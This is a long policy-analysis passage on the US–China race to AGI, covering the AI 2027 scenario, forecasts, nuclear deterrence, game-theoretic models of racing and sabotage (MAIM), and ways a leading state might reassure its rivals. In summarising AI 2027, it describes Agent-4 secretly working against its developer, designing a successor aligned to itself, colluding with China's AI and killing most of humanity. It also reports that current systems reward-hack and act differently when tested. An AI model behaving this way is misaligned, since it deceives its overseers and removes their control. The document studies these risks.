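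AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure how much faster AI methods improve with AI's help. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its methods as much in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better methods account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from adding compute, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

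| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | 1.5 | About six months behind, with 12% of the world's AI compute |
| January–February 2027 | 3 | Steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 and 10% of compute |
| September 2027 | 50 | Still two months behind |

China's strategy is to concentrate its AI resources in one project. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers gradually move to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute. American companies together have 70 per cent of the world's compute, seven times China's share, but they compete with one another, and OpenBrain, the leading American project, has only 20 per cent. OpenBrain therefore has about twice as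 much compute as DeepCent.

The theft takes less than two hours. An insider's credentials give the attackers access to about 25 servers, and each leaks about 4 per cent of the model, slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in network traffic. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has disconnected the zone from outside networks. Even with the stolen weights, China's DeepCent is still working at about half of OpenBrain's pace six months later, mainly because it has less compute for running the model and testing ideas.

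OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 25 to 50 at about this time, so a two-month lag equals roughly four to eight years of ordinary research on methods. How much that matters depends on how much remains to be discovered. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) gives the example of a field that ordinary research would exhaust in 5 to 10 years. A project with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days, and a rival with a multiplier of 40 would need 46 to 91 days. The rival would therefore reach the same limits a month or two after the leader, plus whatever delay it started with, and from then on the two would differ mainly in compute. A lead in methods keeps growing only while the limits are far away, so a leader close to them would have only weeks to turn its advantage into something lasting.

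In September 2027, researchers find signs that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, is secretly working against the company. The evidence is circumstantial, and a pause to investigate could let China take the lead. In October, after the researchers' warning leaks to the press, a new joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story splits into two endings at this point.

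In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims and soon advises most senior American officials. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty, but the President turns them down because the United States is winning. Both countries let AI run their weapons programmes and new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The Chinese and American AIs then negotiate a peace that benefits only themselves, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By then the United States has had more wealth and weapons than any state in history for two years, but its government no longer controls them, and China's government has also lost control of its own.

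In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control. It begins from the same point, with the United States holding a short lead and far more compute. Under a plan the White House drew up in August, the government would take over other American companies' data centres, raising OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent, against DeepCent's 10. That advantage could let Washington spend time on safety and still finish ahead of China. It would also leave enormous power with the few people who direct the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the choice to slow down but do not recommend either ending as a plan. Their later scenario, *AI 2040*, explores an international agreement instead.

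In the race ending, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan and its chip factories, and the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, but neither government acts. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the trailing state ask for a treaty when it sees defeat coming, whereas Amadori and colleagues would consider a preventive attack likely at that point.

### Which milestones *AI 2027* got right

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in an AXRP interview (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, even though any one detailed story may be unlikely. When they published it in April 2025, they thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median dates were later. For example, a forecaster can give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to arrive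 after 2030.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The first four rows below come from their grading. The other rows compare the predictions with Epoch AI's estimates, Gul's account of China's AI companies and the AI Security Institute's hacking test.

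| Milestone | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research, end of 2025 | About 1.5 times | Behind schedule |
| China's share of AI compute, 2026 | 12% | About 10% |
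| China's lag behind the best American models | About six months | Seven months on average since 2023 |
| China merges its leading AI projects | From mid-2026 | Dozens of developers still compete |
| AI nearly matches the best human hackers | Early 2027 | Models beat a hardened network in December 2026 |

The story did well on the balance of resources between the two countries and on hacking. Its largest miss so far is China's centralised programme. A government could hide some of the coordination, but in the story the zone has enough power by mid-2026 for the largest computing cluster in the world, which would be hard to hide. This matters because centralisation keeps DeepCent close to OpenBrain. If Chinese developers keep dividing a tenth of the world's compute among themselves, the best American project should have a longer lead than in the story, and Beijing might have more reason to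 fear it.

### When AI could take over AI research

Forecasts for automated coding, the first big step, moved earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per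 cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Most of the change came from a single estimate by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which would put real progress five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

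METR said it would not be surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Under the forecasters' model, a speed-up this large by November had a less than 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, so either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high. The forecasters favour the first explanation, and several simpler methods support them. Extending recent trends without further acceleration suggests a superhuman AI researcher by late 2027, and other extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. However, some of these methods rely on AI companies' reports of their own productivity.

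Both measures of pace can be right. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared levels, such as test scores and valuations, while the November update is about how much AI speeds up research. If the speed-up is real, those levels should start to catch up with the story during 2027.

Other researchers expect a longer wait. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from late November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Forecasts varied just as widely in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy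 researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

Such dates differ partly because of different assumptions about how much a shortage of compute will slow automated research. Even in *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, speed up research on methods only 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments to run. If experiments slow research more than that, a lead will grow more slowly and rivals will have longer to respond.

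### Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A state that wants to dominate all others has to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House volume, thinks AI is unlikely to make that possible. Before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an invasion because some of its weapons might survive a first strike, and that would still be true if an AI boom doubled American output.

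To escape such retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed or disabled all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or an almost perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, using thousands of components that nobody could test together. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target it rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one target survives and the attacker could lose a city.

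The defender can also make the task harder, even without advanced AI. Fearon suggests decoys, random movements and missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. Against a perfect missile shield, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. It could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Such tables would still work after a discovery like the one Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026, because a properly used random code has no mathematical weakness.

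The calculation above is too favourable to the defender if one flaw affects every weapon. An attacker who found a fault in the command network could disable many launchers at once, so the launchers would no longer fail independently. Fearon replies that such damage is likely to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

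Fearon also asks what limits a superintelligence would face, because a debate in which AI can do anything is unproductive. A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, predict a general's private coin toss or skip the time it takes to build factories and train crews. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about a superintelligence's methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a good reason to doubt any confident claim about what superintelligence could do, including the claim that it would bring dominance.

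Submarine designs last for decades, so the countermeasures work only if a threatened state begins them early enough. Fearon's case is strong if the state has several years' warning. But if AI could design, build and deploy new sensors and weapons within months, as the robot factories of *AI 2027* imply, the state might still be protecting itself against the previous generation of threats.

A secure nuclear arsenal makes conquest of the homeland far too dangerous, but it does not stop a rival from winning markets and allies, and it does not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear-armed ally. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. A large AI lead could therefore change who controls a disputed island, or whose terms a neighbour accepts, even while the United States and China could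 still destroy each other.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. An expected shift in power can prevent a settlement even if neither side is mistaken about the facts. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon set out the general theory in his 1995 article "Rationalist explanations for war".

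Suppose two countries are competing over influence worth 100 units, 10 this year and 90 in all later years, and a war would do 10 units' worth of damage to each. The trailing country would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year. By next year, the leading country's AI will have cut that chance to 5 per cent.

- If they fight now, the trailing country can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, and the leader 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.
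- Peace preserves all 100 units, so any division that gives the trailing country between 30 and 50 is better for both.
- Most of the trailing country's share would have to come in later years. By then, fighting would bring it 0.05 × 90 − 10, which is less than nothing, so the leader could simply stop paying.
- The most that the leader can hand over this year is 10. Since 10 is less than 30, the trailing country attacks.

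Both would have preferred a deal at 40, but the leader cannot commit to keeping it later. The outcome depends on how fast power shifts. If the trailing country's chance of winning fell only to 35 per cent, fighting next year would still be worth 0.35 × 90 − 10 = 21.5. The trailing country would then need just 8.5 units this year to be willing to wait, and the leader has 10 to give. An intelligence explosion might shift power too quickly for the kind of bargain that a gradual rise allows.

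Whether a country attacks also depends on how much it would lose in a war. In the first example, the trailing country attacks only if it would lose less than 30 from war, and its losses from nuclear retaliation would be far greater than that. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other: nuclear retaliation would be too damaging, officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might not end the rival's programme. But they also note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, and with it all its independence, might accept a similar risk, especially if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival country. Covert sabotage would harm the attacker less than open war, so it could look worthwhile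 where a missile strike would not.

War can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government could also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Each side may then refuse to compromise because it expects to win.

### Whether a faster race would be more stable

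Kreps thinks uncertainty is the greater danger, and argues that faster development could therefore make the world safer. The risk comes during the long period when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close a rival is, and reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period. It resembles the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once developed, AGI could help governments simulate a crisis, see how a rival might interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and avoid escalation that neither side wants.

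Her argument assumes moderate openness, meaning rivals can see one another's test results, computing sites and disclosures about new models. Competition gives them reasons to hide this information. Leading American companies already keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and fear of Chinese theft gives Washington a reason to favour secrecy too.

Openness also affects the two causes of war differently. It helps governments that would otherwise overestimate their chances, but it doesn't make the leading state's promises binding, and it can show a trailing state exactly when its last chance to attack will pass. Amadori and colleagues expect an attack to be more likely if AI progress is predictable or if the leading state fails to hide how far its programme has advanced. Faster development increases this risk because the same shift in power happens in fewer years. It looks stabilising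 only if AGI changes the balance of power modestly, in which case uncertainty is the main problem.

Brundage adds that hurried developers take fewer precautions. External safety tests of new models now typically last days or weeks, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures may explain part of the change, but Brundage notes that companies still release systems with known faults. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before any leader can stop it, leaving no time to use a hotline.

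The same haste could cause the loss of control that Amadori and colleagues predict. Current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, and Rendall and colleagues point out that many can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Developers need time to find out whether good behaviour in tests will last. In *AI 2027*, the committee has a lead of at most two months that it could use to investigate this, but six of its ten members decide against giving up even that much.

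Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it could persuade China to start racing. The United States would then have less time for safety work than if it had moved more slowly, and China would have better reasons to consider an attack.

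## Whether to race, hold back or sabotage a rival

Whether a country gains by racing towards AGI depends on what its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Game theory is the mathematics of such linked choices. Its models give each side a payoff for each outcome, which is a number for how much that side values it. They are used to find equilibria, which are pairs of choices that neither side would want to change on its own.

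Much of the disagreement is about whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over cheating in The Corked Bottle, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. A promise not to race then means little, because both sides want to break it. In a trust dilemma, each side does better by holding back as long as the other does too, so a government only needs enough confidence that its rival will keep its word.

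### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the rivalry between the two countries as a game. In the simplest version, each country chooses once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. The paper then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might yield, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition gives the two countries more reason to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation on nonproliferation can become worthwhile for both countries only in the last version, which adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

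It is surprising that repeated play doesn't help, because a side that cheats today can usually expect punishment tomorrow. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out a complication: AGI arrives only once, and its arrival ends the game. In their model, the country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but if one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls from 0.5 to x. Accelerating alone is therefore worth

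(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from accelerating is larger than c, and a trust dilemma when c is larger. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 15 and a trust dilemma if c is 25.

In the repeated version, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. Cooperation can survive even if c is a little too small, provided holding back yields more in the meantime. Suppose c is 15 and each round lasts a year. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, holding back has to yield about 0.6 more per year than racing alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to yield 5 more. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, so the shorter forecasts of November 2026 make it harder,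 unless they also convince governments that the risks are larger.

In this model the danger, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Holding back therefore does not make a country safer once its rival is racing, and it remains an equilibrium for both to race however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result would change if a second country joining the race increased the danger.

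### How much risk makes holding back worthwhile

In the following table, which uses invented numbers, each side that races adds to the risk of disaster. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's, before counting that risk.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −5, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5, which averages 2.5. Each racer also adds a probability p of a disaster that lowers both sides' payoffs by 100. One racer therefore lowers each side's expected payoff by 100p, and two racers lower it by 200p.

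- If the rival holds back, racing brings 10 − 100p and holding back brings 5. Racing is better if p is below 5 per cent.
- If the rival races, racing brings 2.5 − 200p and holding back brings −5 − 100p. Racing is better if p is below 7.5 per cent.

| p | Rival holds back: race or hold back | Rival races: race or hold back | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 or 5 | −5.5 or −9 | Both race |
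| 6% | 4 or 5 | −9.5 or −11 | Both race, or both hold back |
| 8% | 2 or 5 | −13.5 or −13 | Both hold back |

Below 5 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 7.5 per cent, holding back is always better. Between the two, the outcome is stable if both sides race or if both hold back, and a government's better choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. At 6 per cent, it should hold back if it is more than 60 per cent confident. At 7 per cent, 20 per cent confidence is enough.

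Nobody knows the true value of p, so governments act on their beliefs about it and about each other's beliefs. A government that puts p at 6 per cent would like both sides to hold back. But if it thinks its rival puts p at 4 per cent, it will expect the rival to race and will race too. If one side actually puts p at 4 per cent and the other at 8, the less worried side races, while the more worried side holds back and falls behind. The more worried side then has a good reason to share its best evidence of danger, even if it would normally keep that evidence secret, though its rival may suspect a trick.

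Safety research can also backfire here if a modest improvement persuades governments that a race is now safe enough. Suppose it cuts p from 8 to 4 per cent. Both sides now race, so the total chance of disaster rises from zero to about 8 per cent, and each side's expected payoff falls from 5 to −5.5. This is no reason to avoid safety research, since the same improvement would help both sides if they were going to race anyway.

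### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters of racing think that the first country to control AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that China will try to develop it if the United States doesn't. Some add that racing would bring benefits such as cures for diseases sooner, and that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe.

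*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions that it says the argument for racing needs, and tries to show that together they defeat that argument. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

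- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack first. The United States could avoid this if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres are too large. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.
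- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage over a rival with good AI of its own requires a very fast jump in ability. That is also when researchers would have least time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat other countries' armed forces could defeat its owner's too.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. A project meant to protect democracy from China could end it at home.

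Spying makes the problem worse for the leader, because rivals who can steal its work keep up, and rivals who can't have more reason to attack.

The risk of extinction alone would not stop a race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it builds. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma and that checks on a rival's compliance need not be perfect. In their sample payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0 (correcting what looks like a swap of two entries in their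 printed table). With these numbers, a government should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will.

That figure is so low because a country that misplaces its trust loses very little in their example, getting 0 instead of 1. But they also assume that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. If the country lost 30 instead of 1, the confidence needed would rise to 79 per cent. Their assumption makes mutual restraint more attractive, but it also makes holding back alone very dangerous, so verification would have to be much better than they suggest.

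A supporter of racing can also reply that the trap fully applies only to governments that are sure of both assumptions. A government that sees a one in five chance of a decisive advantage might race as a precaution, while a rival with the same doubts would be unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop it. This reply weakens the argument about war but does less to answer the danger of losing control. It also removes much of the original case for racing, since a decisive advantage is now only a one in five chance.

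Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that safety research may need advanced AI, but point out that racing leaves less time to use it. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of tests that warn of danger, which are of little use to a country that feels unable to stop. Even if researchers fully solved the technical problem, other risks would remain, including deliberate misuse by those who control the AI and preventive war by their rivals.

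Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Counting the risks lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because a country gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. To make the case against racing, they therefore also argue that winning may not bring domination, because a rival that is only slightly behind could still defend itself, and that a country can influence whether its rival races. They are unsure what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

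### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that an American Manhattan Project would be a mistake, because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for the result. They have no faith in a voluntary halt either, because armed forces want the same hacking abilities and autonomy that would trigger it. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain both sides, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

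The threat can come from any capable state that sees a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence. It has several levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
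| Physical attack | Missile strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues single out fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", as especially worth deterring. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival would have reason to intervene because it could end up at the mercy of the country that succeeded or of an AI that nobody controlled.

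The worked example above shows how the threat of sabotage could deter a racer. If p is 2 per cent, a lone racer expects a payoff of 8, which is better than the 5 from holding back. If sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of ruining the project and leaving the racer with nothing, the expected payoff falls to 4.8, and holding back becomes slightly better. Sabotage can deter without working every time, and the victim doesn't have to know who did it. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the threat is to stop a project before it pays off, rather than to punish an attack afterwards.

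Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a sabotaged country loses only its AI programme, which it would also lose by giving in. In the example, this is true if the rival is racing too, because holding back then means coming second, and the country has little to lose by carrying on. If the rival is holding back, giving in is worth 5 and a ruined project is worth nothing. A threat of sabotage can therefore deter only if the country making it also makes a believable promise not to race. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that the threat is useful even against a country determined to race, because protecting a project from attack takes money and time away from research.

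Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that is already emerging, not calling for attacks. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell each other what they would do at each level of escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also want governments to agree not to bury data centres beyond a rival's reach, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. They intend the standoff to be temporary. Eventually, the powers would develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

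### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A state can only stop a rival's AI project if it can detect it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that developers could hide data centres or spread the work over many sites, and that even an open project would be hard for a foreign government to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off enormous heat, and that security at most AI companies is lax. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted their ideas.

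They are right about the buildings, but a satellite picture does not show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model, which is the difference that matters here. Even METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a wide range. A foreign intelligence agency might have better access through spies, but it would also have to persuade its own leaders of what it found. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might watch the right project and still miss its importance.

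The red line is the weakest part of the scheme. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. David Abecassis, another critic, fears instead that fully autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that vague threats often work. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has yet brought down the US power grid.

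Everyone notices a failed power grid within minutes, however, while the automation of research has no comparably obvious moment. AI may already be speeding up research considerably at one company, and people could still be doing some of the work when research is three or even ten times faster. A rival that waits for *full* autonomy may wait too long, but one that acts early will be attacking something its own companies also do. Delaney suggests that small attacks could show where the line is. That might work if the victim knows that they are attacks, but not if all it sees is a training run that failed for no clear reason.

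Sabotage also has to work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international halt, says deterrence would require, among other things, a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attackers can count on this, since owners can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or put it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground takes three to five times as long, would push total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and still leaves a project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

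They are probably right for the next few years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels. A company at the fifth could resist the best-resourced states. Attackers may not keep this advantage, though. The country with the strongest AI will also have the strongest automated hackers and defenders, as the British tests of December 2026 suggest. The trailing country most needs sabotage to work, but its chances get worse as it falls further behind. It may have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and relying on missiles later.

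A missile attack on a rival's AI projects could escalate, and so could a cyberattack. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the American government believes that too, China's threat of sabotage won't deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the tension comes from the pursuit of superintelligence itself, and that agreeing on levels of response in advance is safer than improvising them. This is a fair answer to critics who blame their proposal for every risk of a race, but it doesn't show that a country would stay at the lower levels after those had failed. Commercial data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim might mistake a limited attack on AI for the start of a much larger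 one.

Delaney breaks the question into three steps, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by 10 points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 points gives 15 per cent. Even 39 per cent is too low for a government to base its security on, but it is far too high for anyone planning where to build a data centre to ignore.

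The two views lead to different security policies. A government that wants to win should protect its AI projects against everyone, while one that wants mutual vulnerability should leave them open to the best foreign intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favor mutual vulnerability, recommend protection against well-financed terrorists but not against the most capable states. Both kinds of government would benefit from better ways to verify an agreement and from research that makes AI easier to control.

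### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A rival that did not fear destruction would have less reason for sabotage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if it became able to. Under their proposal, the United States could still develop and lead in the technology. They argue that restraint would be good for America because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won.

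The promise runs into the commitment problem again, because a country that could dominate all the others might not care about the penalties for breaking its word. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until it had won. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and having great power may also change the leaders who made the promise.

Patell and Guest admit that reassurance would probably fail if China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But real governments are much less certain. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America will get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. Multiplied together, these put the risk of destruction at 10 per cent. If Beijing would risk war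 at anything above 8 per cent, American promises would only have to lower the 40 per cent estimate to 30 per cent, which would reduce the overall risk to 7.5 per cent. A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only until it does.

The methods fall into two groups. Costly signals are acts that would hurt a state with bad intentions, such as public commitments that would damage its reputation if it broke them. Foreclosure guarantees make trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. Delaney describes a strong version, in which the AI must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Without the second requirement, a government could keep its promise with one model and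 break it with the next. But that requirement would also give an AI system authority to resist its own government, which is uncomfortably close to a loss of human control.

Foreign governments would have to believe that the restriction was real and that it bound the American state as well as one company. They may not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research finding that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military analysts treated the private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.

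Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any of this would be enough, since Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from American assurances. That is a good reason not to rely on assurances alone. But threatening sabotage also works only if it comes with reassurance, because a country will not give up its project under threat if it expects its rival to carry on.

Other researchers at RAND want to make the outcome of the race matter less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience measures, which are meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. In the worked example, resilience reduces the loss from coming second. If the loser gets −1 instead of −5, holding back is always better once the risk exceeds 5.5 per cent, rather than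 7.5 per cent. A government that put p at 6 per cent could then hold back without trusting its rival.

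## One country outgrowing the rest of the world

In August 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that the country leading in AI could dominate the world through economic growth alone, without fighting a war, sabotaging anyone's data centres or breaking any international norm. He calls the argument speculative, and it does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader or rely on nuclear weapons to resist it.

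### Why accelerating growth widens gaps

Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, with output rising by about the same percentage each year. If two countries with outputs of 60 and 40 both grow by 5 per cent a year for 15 years, their outputs reach 125 and 83. The difference between them more than doubles, but the larger country still produces 60 per cent of their combined output.

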